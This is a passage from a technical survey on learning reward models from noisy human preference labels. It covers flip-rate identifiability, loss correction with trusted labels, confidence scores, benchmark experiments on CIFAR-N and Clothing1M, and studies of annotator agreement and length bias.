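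The specialist condition is mild with many classes, since a bird expert does not need to know about cars. With two labels it is severe, because an annotator who recognises every win for A and never labels a win for B as a win for A makes no errors. In a result for unlimited data, Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu replace the specialists and near-anchor points with the condition that annotators and examples be sufficiently varied. With two labels, this requires exact anchor points, an annotator who never chooses A when B is better, and an annotator who never chooses B when A is better. Neither annotator has to be perfect, since the first may miss half of the wins for A. A further version keeps the exact anchor points but needs only one annotator whose labels are informative. All of these results assume that an annotator's flip rates are the same for every example.

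If flip rates vary by both annotator and example, there is too little data to estimate each one. *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives every label its own matrix of flip rates. With two flip rates per matrix, 10,000 comparisons with three votes each have 60,000 unknown rates and 30,000 votes. The paper therefore adds the assumption that similar annotators make similar mistakes. Its method trains one network on everyone's labels, adjusts the last layer for each annotator, and then corrects each annotator's estimate using similar annotators. The first network needs examples with reliable labels, which come from the distillation method described earlier, so the approach also depends on a limit on flip rates.

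### When all annotators share a bias

A bias shared by all annotators violates Dawid and Skene's independence assumption when the learner pools comparisons that the bias affects differently. If every annotator favours long answers, one annotator's error on a comparison suggests that the better response was the shorter one, so the next annotator is more likely to be wrong too.

In the earlier example, annotators err 10% of the time when the better response is longer and 70% of the time when it is shorter. If each case makes up half of the data, positions are shuffled, and the learner ignores length, the average flip rate is 40%. Two annotators agree on 82% of comparisons when the better response is longer and 58% when it is shorter, or 70% overall. For 70% agreement, the agreement formula gives a flip rate of 18%.

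The estimate would be the same 18% if annotators erred 30% of the time on the second kind instead of 70%, because two people who are both usually wrong agree as often as two who are both usually right. Unlimited votes per comparison would not separate the two cases, because in both, A's vote share is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, with each value equally common. A share of 0.7 means that A is better if the error rate on the second kind is 30%, but that annotators wrongly preferred a longer A if that rate is 70%.

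Adding annotators makes the majority vote less accurate in the comparisons where 70% of them err. Three votes produce a wrong majority 78% of the time, and a hundred votes almost always do. In these comparisons, more independent annotators increase confidence in the wrong answer instead of producing the exponential improvement that the survey reports.

Recording length would help in this example. If annotators err 70% of the time on the second kind, the longer response wins most of the votes in every comparison, and if they err 30% of the time, it does so in only half of them. But a developer who saw the longer response win every comparison would still have to decide whether annotators were biased or longer responses really were better.

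Some crowdsourcing models allow for shared errors. Li, Xia and colleagues mention one that splits each annotator's noise into a common part and an individual part, but Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu point out that it has no identifiability proof. The survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues describes another, in which each group of annotators has a hidden label that is a noisy version of the true one, and each member's label departs from the group's label independently. If all annotators share one bias, there is only one group. Their votes can reveal the group's label for each comparison, but this is still a single noisy label, which is not enough to identify flip rates. The three-label theorem would then need three groups with independent errors, such as crowd workers, domain experts and automated tests.

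## Proofs that use trusted labels or confidence scores

If some true labels are available, a developer can measure flip rates directly instead of inferring them from how often annotators agree. A trusted subset is a small set of examples whose labels the developer takes to be true, for instance because experts checked them or tests showed which program works. If an ordinary annotator also labeled one of these examples, comparing the two labels shows whether the annotator erred. The developer then uses the estimated flip rates to correct the training loss on the remaining examples. Trusted examples can be close calls, unlike most anchor points.

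### Correcting the loss when the flip rates are known

Natarajan and colleagues derived the correction for class-dependent noise. Write L(A) for the model's loss on a comparison if the label is A, and L(B) for its loss if the label is B. When an annotator records A, the learner replaces L(A) with

[(1 − ρ₋₁) · L(A) − ρ₁ · L(B)] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁).

When an annotator records B, the two labels and the two flip rates trade places. Suppose A is truly better. The annotator records A with probability 1 − ρ₁ and B with probability ρ₁, so the expected numerator is

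(1 − ρ₁) · [(1 − ρ₋₁) · L(A) − ρ₁ · L(B)] + ρ₁ · [(1 − ρ₁) · L(B) − ρ₋₁ · L(A)].

The L(B) terms cancel, and the L(A) terms add up to (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁) · L(A). Dividing by 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁ leaves L(A), the loss on the true label. For example, if both flip rates are 0.25, a vote for A counts as 1.5 · L(A) − 0.5 · L(B).

This calculation treats each comparison separately, so it also works for instance-dependent noise if the learner has the flip rates for each comparison.

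*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the same correction to direct preference optimization, with one known flip rate ε for all comparisons. For models that train only a final layer on fixed features, it proves an error bound proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), where n is the number of comparisons. By this bound, matching the accuracy of clean labels takes 4 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 0.25 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

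With the logistic loss, a very flexible model that sees one label per comparison can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening every reward gap in the direction of the recorded label. L(B) − L(A) is the model's reward gap in favour of A, so at a flip rate of 0.25 the corrected loss for a vote for A is L(A) minus half the gap, which keeps falling as the gap grows. Natarajan and colleagues avoid this by assuming a bounded loss and a limited family of models.

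*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model's predictions instead. If the model gives A a probability p of being better, A's predicted vote share is (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p), and training fits this share to the recorded labels. The loss can't fall without limit, and pairs that the model ranks very differently from the annotator have almost no influence on training.

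These methods don't reveal the flip rate. Natarajan and colleagues and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, and Wang and colleagues treat it as an adjustable setting because nobody observes the true value. They also prove that overestimating it does no harm, but the proof assumes that one response is always certainly better. If A is better with probability 0.8 and the flip rate is 0.1, A gets 74% of the votes. A learner that assumes a flip rate of 0.2 then infers that A is better with probability 0.9, which raises the reward gap from 1.4 to 2.2.

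### Gold loss correction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, measured the rates with a trusted subset. Their method, gold loss correction, estimates one transition matrix for the whole dataset:

1. Train a model on the noisy labels, so that it predicts the probability of each noisy label for any example.
2. Run the model on the trusted examples whose true label is A and average its predictions. The average probability of B estimates ρ₁. Do the same for B to estimate ρ₋₁.
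3. Train a new model, correcting its predictions with these rates on the noisy examples and leaving them uncorrected on the trusted ones.

One test of gold loss correction used short film reviews labelled positive or negative, with trusted labels for 5% of the data. Averaged over flip rates from 0 to 1, the error was 50.2% without correction, 45.4% with training on the trusted labels alone, and 24.9% with gold loss correction. The method still works when most noisy labels are wrong, because the trusted labels show whether the noisy ones are mostly right or mostly wrong.

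The gains were smaller when errors depended on the example. In one test, a weak image classifier supplied the noisy labels for CIFAR-10, and only 40% of them were correct. The correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% of the data trusted, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10% trusted. Hendrycks and colleagues note that leaving the trusted examples uncorrected lets the method handle "a degree of instance-dependency", but they attribute most of its gains to the matrix.

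The second step also requires the noisy label and the true label to be independent once the example is known. This holds if the example determines the true label, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose A is better with probability 0.8 in half of the comparisons and 0.2 in the other half, and annotators never err. Among trusted examples where A is better, 80% come from the first half, so the model's average predicted probability for A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The estimated flip rate is then 0.32 instead of zero. A developer who has annotators' labels for the trusted examples can avoid this by counting the errors in those labels.

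### One equation with two unknown flip rates

Suppose experts judge one batch of comparisons and ordinary annotators judge another batch of the same type. The developer learns the clean probability from the first batch and the vote share from the second, but no comparison has both labels. The earlier formula for the vote share is then the only equation relating the two unknown flip rates. If η is 0.9 and the vote share is 0.7, the formula becomes 0.9 · ρ₁ − 0.1 · ρ₋₁ = 0.2. The pair (ρ₁, ρ₋₁) could be (0.22, 0), (0.25, 0.25) or (0.29, 0.6). The developer therefore learns fairly precisely how often annotators miss a better A, but almost nothing about how often they miss a better B.

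If the two rates are equal, the equation has one unknown, and the solution is

ε = (vote share − η) / (1 − 2η).

In the example, this is −0.2/−0.8 = 0.25. The formula fails at η = ½ and is unreliable near it. If η is 0.55 and the flip rate is 0.25, the vote share is 0.525, and measuring it as 0.515 raises the estimated flip rate to 0.35.

Collecting expert and annotator labels on the same comparisons solves the problem without assuming equal flip rates. Suppose A is the longer response in 400 comparisons, and experts find A better in 200 and B better in the other 200. If annotators choose B in 20 of the first 200 and A in 140 of the other 200, the flip rate is 0.1 when the longer response is better and 0.7 when the shorter one is.

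In the previous section, triples of votes could not distinguish the case where A is better in only half of the comparisons from one where A is better in all of them and half are harder. A few trusted labels can, because in the first case the chance that the trusted labels for five randomly chosen comparisons all favour A is about 3%.

### How many trusted labels a flip rate takes

Measuring a flip rate takes far more labels than choosing between two such explanations. For a flip rate near 0.25, a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires

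1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 290

trusted labels. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

The developer needs this number for each type of comparison and, if the flip rates differ, for each true label. For example, to measure a length bias, the developer needs about 290 comparisons where the better response is longer and another 290 where it is shorter. If the shorter response is better in only 10% of comparisons, the developer has to check about 2,900 random comparisons to find 290 such cases.

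Even a 5-point margin of error in the flip rate can be too wide to recover reward gaps. With a vote share of 0.7, a flip rate of 0.2 gives a clean probability of 0.83, 0.25 gives 0.9, and 0.3 gives 1. The corresponding reward gaps are 1.6, 2.2 and infinity. Showing that annotators are right more often than not takes far fewer trusted labels. If the flip rate is 0.25, a margin of 25 points is enough, which requires about a dozen labels for each type.

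All of these numbers depend on the trusted labels being correct. If experts err 10% of the time, independently of the annotators, a flip rate of 0.25 looks like 0.3. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes as the annotators, the flip rate can look lower than it is.

### Covering every region where errors differ

Trusted labels reveal flip rates only for the kinds of comparison they cover. A developer might trust only coding and arithmetic comparisons, because tests can check the responses. Suppose the flip rate is 0.1 for those comparisons and 0.4 for requests for advice. An advice comparison with a clean probability of 0.9 then has a vote share of 0.58, and correcting it with the 0.1 rate gives a clean probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9.

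For the same reason, Cheng and colleagues added randomly chosen examples to their distilled ones. Choosing a trusted subset at random also makes sense, with extra sampling of rare types where necessary.

Even a random subset leaves most comparisons without a trusted label, so the learner needs an assumption to extend the flip rates to them. It could assume that each type of comparison has one pair of rates, or that the rates change smoothly with properties such as the difference in length between the two responses. The assumptions about parts, groups and smoothness from earlier sections also work here, and trusted labels make them easier to check because the developer can hold some out to test the predicted flip rates.

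*Instant* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to extend flip rates from examples that people have labelled to unlabelled examples. A classifier trained on the true labels of the first set supplies noisy labels for the second. On the first set, the learner sees both the true label and the classifier's guess, so it trains the network on these pairs to predict T(x), then applies it to the second set. This assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of errors on both sets, but it will usually make fewer errors on the first because it was trained on those labels.

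Li and colleagues argue that the transition matrix T(x) is identifiable when each class has more than three labelled examples. They rely on the three-label theorem, which requires three noisy labels for the same example. Different examples can have different transition matrices, so the argument also needs an assumption about how those matrices are related.

### Using trusted labels without estimating flip rates

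A learner can also cancel the effect of noisy labels without estimating flip rates. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, do this for models that generate images. They add two averages:

- the loss on the cheap labels, over all comparisons;
- the loss on the true label minus the loss on the cheap label, over the trusted comparisons.

If the trusted comparisons are a random sample, the two cheap-label losses cancel in expectation, leaving only the loss on true labels. This works however inaccurate the cheap labels are, even if their errors depend on the example and the true label.

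When a quarter of the comparisons have trusted labels, each error found in a cheap label counts four times, because it also stands in for errors in three unchecked comparisons. If some comparisons are more likely to be checked than others, each error is weighted by one divided by its comparison's chance of being checked. A 5% chance gives a weight of 20, and a type of comparison that experts never check would need an infinite weight. Pham and colleagues therefore require bounded weights. In their experiments, the method used 25% of the human labels and came close to the results of full human labelling.

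*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that cheap labels can contribute only a little to this kind of correction. If the method is unbiased, the variance of each training step can't fall below a limit proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of trusted labels, no matter how many cheap labels the learner adds. The only exception is when the training signals from the two kinds of label are perfectly correlated.

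Under the formula, if the training signals have a correlation of c with the true labels, n trusted labels are worth at most n/(1 − c²). When A and B are equally common, labels with a flip rate of 0.25 have a correlation of 0.5 with the true labels. If the training signals have the same correlation, 300 trusted labels are worth at most 400.

This limit does not apply if the flip rate is known to be 0.25 everywhere. Under Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, noisy labels are then worth about a quarter as much as true ones, so 10,000 noisy labels are worth about 2,500 true ones. An assumption about how flip rates vary is therefore useful even when trusted labels are available, but a wrong one introduces bias.

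Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in return for less variance. Their method uses the trusted labels to estimate how close the cheap labels are to the true ones, and relies more on the cheap labels when they seem close.

### Confidence scores

Annotators could also report how likely each label is to be correct. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, define the score as the probability that the true label matches the recorded one, given the example and the recorded label. For a comparison with the label A, Bayes' rule gives

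1 − ρ₁(x) = score · vote share / η(x).

The learner estimates the vote share with a model trained on the noisy labels. It doesn't know η(x), so it first assumes that η(x) equals the vote share, trains a classifier for one round, uses the classifier's output as the next estimate of η(x), and repeats. The score for a label A gives no direct information about ρ₋₁(x), so the method estimates ρ₋₁(x) with an average from comparisons labelled B.

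With more than two labels, Berthon and colleagues also need anchor points and must assume that the example does not affect which wrong label annotators choose. A comparison has only one possible wrong label, so they need neither for comparisons.

One exact score is not enough to identify the flip rates. If the vote share for A is 0.7 and a vote for A is correct with probability 0.964, η(x) could be anything from about 0.68 to 0.98. A score for each label would be enough. This calculation isn't in their paper, but it follows from their definition:

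η(x) = vote share · score for A + (1 − vote share) · (1 − score for B).

If a vote for B is correct with probability 0.25, η(x) is 0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.9, and both flip rates are 0.25.

These scores are hard to obtain for comparisons. If one response is certainly better, the exact score is either 1 or 0, so anyone who could report it would already know the true label. A realistic score is an average over similar comparisons, which can mislead if they involve different kinds of error. For example, labels with a score of 0.8 might be correct 65% of the time when they favour the longer response and 95% of the time when they favour the shorter one. If the two cases are equally common, the score is correct on average, but it is too high for labels that favour the longer response and too low for the rest.

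Berthon and colleagues added random errors with a mean of zero to the confidence scores, and their method still performed well, but this does not test systematic overconfidence. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with labels from shopping websites, the method reached 73.35% accuracy, compared with 70.11% for the next best method. The scores came from a classifier that they had trained and calibrated on labels checked by people, so this result also depended on a trusted subset.

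### Could "slightly better" serve as a confidence score?

Developers often collect ratings that resemble confidence scores. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models rated the preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta then treated the top two ratings as the same in training and discarded comparisons with the other two.

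Liu and colleagues want to use all the ratings. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% share corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. They assume that the ratings, converted to numbers, average to the share of the population that prefers the response.

But the share of people who prefer a response can differ from the probability that the label is correct. If most people fall for a fluent wrong answer, an annotator can correctly report that 75% would prefer it. Without instructions to estimate that share, "slightly better" probably describes the size of the difference between the responses. An annotator can be certain that fixing one typo makes a response slightly better, but quite unsure whether a proof is valid and therefore much better than the alternative.

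A developer could turn ratings into scores by checking how often the labels at each rating match trusted labels. Annotators who favour long answers may call a longer, worse response "significantly better", so the developer would have to check labels favouring the longer response separately from those favouring the shorter one. With four ratings, there would be eight groups to check, which would take roughly 2,300 trusted labels at about 290 per group.

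## Experiments on classification datasets with artificial and human errors

Researchers have tested most of these methods on photographs, where they know the true labels and can use a program to add errors. The usual program for instance-dependent noise is unsuitable for comparisons because they have only two labels, and with two labels its errors no longer depend on the example. Human errors do depend on the example, but high accuracy on human-labelled photographs does not show that a method's assumption about those errors is correct.

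### The standard generator and its collapse with two labels

Xia and colleagues start with correct labels and a target noise rate, such as 0.4. Their program has four steps:

1. Draw a flip rate for each example from a normal distribution centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and cut off at 0 and 1.
2. For each true class, draw a table of random weights that turns an example's features into one score per class.
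3. Drop the score of the true class and convert the others into probabilities that add up to the example's flip rate.
4. Draw the noisy label from these probabilities, with the true label keeping the rest.

Suppose a photograph of a cat is randomly assigned a flip rate of 0.35. The split of this rate among wrong labels depends on the pixels and might be 0.25 for "dog", 0.08 for "deer" and 0.02 for all the others combined. But the pixels don't affect the total, so a nearly identical photograph could be assigned a flip rate of 0.5.

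Comparisons have only one wrong label, so the errors are unrelated to the responses. The data also don't show the variation in flip rates, because the program draws only one label per example. Each label therefore flips with an overall probability of about 0.4, as it would under a constant flip rate. If a developer drew several labels per comparison, the differences in flip rates would show, but no one could predict them from the responses.

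Good results on comparisons corrupted in this way therefore show only that a method can handle the simplest noise model. To test the method against a length bias, a developer has to make the flip rate depend on the pair, for instance by setting it to 0.1 when the better response is longer and 0.7 when it is shorter.

The noise that Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) generate in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* would still depend on the example if there were only two labels. They train a network on the correct labels, average its predictions over all of training, and find the wrong class with the highest average probability for each example. For 20% noise, they flip the 20% of examples where that probability is highest. On comparisons, this would flip the pairs that the network found hardest. However, every flip rate would be 0 or 1, so extra votes on a flipped pair would all be wrong, whereas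 people are more likely to split their votes on a near tie.

Papers don't always make clear which generator they used. *Drainage* (2025) reports results on "part-dependent noise" but describes the noise as based on a neural network's prediction errors, which fits Chen and colleagues' program better than Xia and colleagues'.

Some versions also guarantee that a method's assumption holds in the test. At high noise rates, Xia and colleagues' program can make a wrong label more likely than the correct one. Zhu, Song and Liu prevent this in their copy by capping each wrong label at 90% of the correct label's probability and giving the excess to other classes. Their neighbour-based method requires the correct label to be the most common one, and the cap ensures this. With two labels, no other class could take the excess, and the cap would keep every flip rate below about 0.47.

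### Part-based correction raises accuracy with inaccurate matrices

Xia and colleagues corrupted half of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Their part-based correction reached 54.0%, compared with 44.7% for the best of ten other methods and 38.9% for ordinary training. When 10% of the labels were corrupted, it beat the best other method by only 2 percentage points.

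The estimated flip rates behind these results were inaccurate. For each image, Xia and colleagues summed the absolute differences between the estimated and actual probabilities of the ten labels, so 0 is a perfect estimate and 2 is the worst possible. The average error was 0.95 with a single matrix for the whole dataset, about 0.83 with the part-based matrices, and about 0.80 after the final correction. This means that about 40% of the probability was still on the wrong labels, on average. Accuracy can improve anyway because it depends only on which class has the highest score, but errors this large would distort reward gaps.

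The advantage over a single matrix did not carry over to human errors in a later test. Zhu, Song and Liu paid people to label the CIFAR-10 training images again, with one label per image:

| Method | Accuracy with human labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.5% |
| Part-based correction | 85.9% |
| Correction with a single matrix | 86.8% |
| Neighbour-based estimate | 90.6% |

Each figure is the method's best test-set result at any point in training. A developer without true labels could not identify that point, so the figures somewhat overstate every method's performance.

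On Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photographs with labels from shopping websites, the part-based method reached 71.7% accuracy and the best method with a single matrix reached 71.0%. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the label errors depend on the instance. They are probably right, but a lead of 0.7 points is weak evidence because a different training procedure could easily produce it.

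### Neighbours are only as good as the features

The neighbour-based method requires an image and its two nearest neighbours to belong to the same class. Zhu, Song and Liu checked how often this was true, using features from networks they had trained until the networks fitted nearly all of the training labels.

| Labels used to train the features | Same class, CIFAR-10 | Same class, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
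| Correct labels | 99.99% | 99.90% |
| 20% artificial noise | 89.1% | 84.3% |
| 40% artificial noise | 79.9% | 68.3% |

The first row is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because that network had already learned the true labels of the same images and would be expected to place images of one class together. A developer who had such labels would not need the method. The lower rows are closer to learning from noisy comparisons, although even in those rows the network learned to separate ten visually distinct classes.

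The neighbour-based estimator works much better with features that do not come from the noisy labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 40% noise described earlier, its average error per matrix entry was 8.4 percentage points with features trained on the noisy labels. Liu and colleagues reduced this to 2.5 by using features designed to separate independent properties. SimCLR, a standard method that learns features without labels, reduced it to 2.9, so most of the improvement seems to come from keeping noisy labels out of the features rather than from separating the properties more cleanly.

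The estimator's error of 8.4 points is also slightly worse than the 8 points that would result from assuming every label is correct. Under that assumption, each row of the matrix would be off by 40 points on the correct label and by another 40 points in total on the wrong ones, which averages 8 points over ten entries.

Estimating separate matrices for different neighbourhoods had mixed results. With 60% artificial noise on CIFAR-10, Zhu, Song and Liu reached 77.4% accuracy with 300 local matrices and 70.7% with a single matrix. At 20% noise the difference was 0.3 points, and on CIFAR-100, where each matrix has 10,000 entries, the single matrix did better. On their human labels, the local matrices had a higher average error than the single matrix (0.110 against 0.097). Local estimates follow the variation in flip rates more closely, but each is estimated from less data.

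### Human errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

The most widely used human labels come from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). For CIFAR-10N, three workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. About 18% of the individual labels and 9.0% of the majority votes were wrong. For CIFAR-100N, one worker per image chose among 100 classes, and 40.2% of the labels were wrong.

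Researchers often report results on "Worst", a harder version of CIFAR-10N in which 40.2% of the labels are wrong. Three workers labeled each image, and Wei and colleagues used a wrong label whenever there was at least one. People made these mistakes, but selecting them required the true labels, so no real annotation process would produce this dataset. If each worker independently has a 30% chance of mislabeling an image, its label in "Worst" is wrong with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

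The published totals rule out a constant flip rate. The following calculation is not in the paper. If every label were wrong with the same probability of 17.7%, independently of the others, 44.2% of images would have at least one wrong label and the majority vote would be wrong on at most 8.3%. The actual figures are 40.2% and 9.0%, so mistakes are concentrated on some images. The totals also imply that all three workers chose the same wrong label for about 240 images.

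The errors could still bunch because of differences between classes. For example, workers labeled trucks as automobiles, and automobiles as trucks, about 25–30% of the time, which a single matrix can represent. Wei and colleagues therefore compared how labels flip for images that belong to the same class but have different features. A hypothesis test supported their conclusion that the errors depend on the instance.

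### The Clothing1M test and what it implies about majorities

Chen and colleagues found a simple way to test for instance dependence. If all images of a class have the same flip rates, nothing else in an image helps predict whether its label is wrong. A network that predicts the noisy labels then has a minimum error rate, however good it is. With two classes and a constant flip rate of 0.3, it would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

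For Clothing1M, this minimum is 38.2%. Chen and colleagues trained a network on half of the million noisy labels, and it mispredicted only 16.1% of the rest. They calculate that the probability of this result under class-dependent noise is below 10^−21250. They treat the flip rates as exact, although these are estimates from a subset with corrected labels. But estimation error is very unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

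The result also implies, though Chen and colleagues do not say so, that the most likely recorded label is wrong for at least 22% of images, if each image has one certain true class. A network that always predicted the true class would disagree with at least 38.2% of the noisy labels. The trained network could do 22 points better only by predicting wrong labels for images where those labels are the most likely to be recorded. Each such image can reduce disagreement by at most its own share of the data, so these images must make up at least 22% of the data. The errors come from shopping websites, so they don't show how often annotators would agree on a wrong answer.

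Developers could run the same check on comparisons. Suppose annotators agree with a random sample of trusted labels 70% of the time, and a reward model predicts new annotators' votes with 80% accuracy. If one response in each pair is certainly better, most annotators must prefer the worse response in at least 10% of pairs. An accuracy of 70% or less would not prove that most annotators prefer the better response in every pair, because the reward model might have failed to learn the annotators' mistakes.

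Networks also have more trouble avoiding predictable errors during training. They usually learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so stopping early helps. Chen and colleagues found that this effect was weaker with their instance-dependent noise. Networks fitted the wrong labels more easily, and their best test accuracy was lower than with random noise at the same rate. Song and colleagues add that, for the same reason, methods that try to select correctly labelled examples can become much worse.

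### Ignoring the noise, with good features

In 2024, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues got the best results on five of the six CIFAR-N label sets without modeling label errors. They took features from DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images, and trained a linear classifier on them as if every label were correct. They reached 98.7% on the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N and 83.2% on CIFAR-100N, where the previous best was 73.8%. On the "Worst" labels they reached 95.7%, slightly below the leading method's 96.3%.

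Much of this lead comes from the features. With features from an older network trained on labelled photographs, the same linear classifier reached 85.3% on "Worst" and 62.9% on CIFAR-100N, below all four leading methods in the comparison. With the DINOv2 features, one noise-resistant training loss raised the result on "Worst" to 96.7%, but none of the alternative losses beat the ordinary one on CIFAR-100N.

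Keeping the classifier simple mattered as well. With a smaller version of DINOv2, the linear classifier reached 91.1% on "Worst". Fine-tuning the whole network on the same labels reduced this to 67.4%, presumably because the network memorised the errors. Developers usually train all of a reward model's layers, so they can't assume that ignoring the noise will work as well for them.

Later papers also use CIFAR-N, though often with much weaker networks. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses it to test methods for detecting wrong labels. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), a small network with ordinary training reaches 61.8% on "Worst", 34 points below the linear classifier of 2024. In the same paper, a loss that reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability raised accuracy by 22 points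 with artificial instance-dependent noise, but by only 13.5 points with the human errors in "Worst", both at a noise rate of 40%.

Ignoring the noise works well on CIFAR-N, which fits the theory because the most common label there is usually right. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues estimated how often it is right by training one classifier on the true labels and another on the noisy ones. They conjecture that even in "Worst" the most likely noisy label is wrong for no more than 4% of images. Results on CIFAR-N therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the most common label is often wrong, as it seems to be in Clothing1M.

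Having ten classes also makes it easier for the correct label to remain the most common one. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong and the errors spread evenly, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features still reached 99.1% accuracy. With 50% noise from Xia and colleagues' generator, it reached 74.7%, probably because the generator assigns many of an image's errors to the same wrong class. But in a two-class simulation by Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, accuracy fell from 89% with 40% of labels flipped to 65% with 50% flipped and 20% with 55% flipped.

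## Measurements of human comparisons: near ties, length and style

Results on photographs may not apply to people choosing between two responses, but researchers have also measured these choices directly. People agree somewhat more when they report strong preferences, which fits the assumption that errors are most common near ties. The assumption that most annotators choose the better response has less support. In two experiments with a known better answer, people made the wrong judgement more than half the time when faced with a longer rival or a persuasive mistake.

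### Agreement and the strength of preferences

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons with three to five annotators each. Annotators rated every pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and had no option for a tie.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used these ratings to test whether people agree more about stronger preferences. They set aside one annotator's vote, kept only cases where the remaining annotators favoured the same response, and checked whether the vote they had set aside agreed. Across 7,165 such votes, it agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' average preference strength was at most 1.5, and every time when the average was higher.

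The 100% figure follows from how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. They kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than 2 points. If two of the votes were 2 and the third favored the other response, the third would be −1 or lower, at least 3 points away, and the comparison would be dropped. The only disagreement left in the dataset is a −1 against two votes of 1. The test therefore could not detect disagreement about stronger preferences, however common it was.

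Cleaning also raises published agreement scores. Cohen's kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 after cleaning. In the earlier dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after its developers removed unreliable annotators and kept the three closest votes.

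Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes, including those in comparisons that the developers had removed. Kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. In 15% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons and 11% of those in MultiPref, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Averaging the votes makes many of these pairs look like near ties, even though several annotators saw a wide gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to taste and unclear prompts. Among the disagreements they examined by hand, the level of detail played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

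Asking the same person twice avoids differences in taste between people. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%) that they had first rated "slightly better" and in 34 of 46 (73.9%) that they had rated "much better". The near-tie assumption predicts this pattern, but the sample is too small to establish it, because the difference is 15 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 22. The percentages also don't convert directly into flip rates, because a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure to repeat the choice. Repeat judgments don't reveal a steady bias towards long answers either, because someone with that bias would make the same mistake both times.

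### Why the votes cannot show which pairs are close

Split votes are a circular way to identify close comparisons when testing whether errors are more common near ties, because errors themselves cause split votes. Suppose five people judge each comparison, one response is always better, and each vote independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, however large the gap in quality. Chance alone then produces a 3–2 split in 44% of comparisons and a unanimous vote in 17%. The majority is wrong in 30% of the 3–2 splits but in only 1.4% of the unanimous votes. Treating the split votes as near ties would therefore make errors seem more common there, even though every comparison is equally hard.

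Reusing votes can also make agreement look perfect. When Khorasani and colleagues compared the combined label with the votes that had produced it, agreement was 100% at every strength, and they rightly draw no conclusion from this. Their main test avoids the problem by leaving the tested vote out of the strength rating, but the rating still comes from other annotators, who may share the same biases.

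A proper test needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the votes.

### Lawyers judging answers of known quality

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the quality of answers in advance by prompting a language model to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a reply brief or checking a contract. The prompts varied six qualities together, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

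Pooling the votes worked much better than relying on individual ones. Excellent answers ranked above intermediate ones in 29 of the 30 tasks and above good ones in 25. The lawyers mostly saw different versions of each answer, so these majorities are about quality levels and could hide wrong majorities on individual pairs.

The higher-quality answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have been right almost every time. To separate quality from length, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. An excellent answer that had been 300 words longer than the weaker one was now about 300 words shorter than the rewrite. Twelve lawyers then judged 300 of their original pairs again, with the rewrites replacing the weaker answers.

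| Pair | Judgements | Excellent answer chosen when it was longer | Excellent answer chosen when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

When length favoured the better answer, lawyers made fewer errors on pairs with the wider quality gap, as the near-tie assumption predicts. The wider gap did not reduce errors when length favoured the weaker answer.

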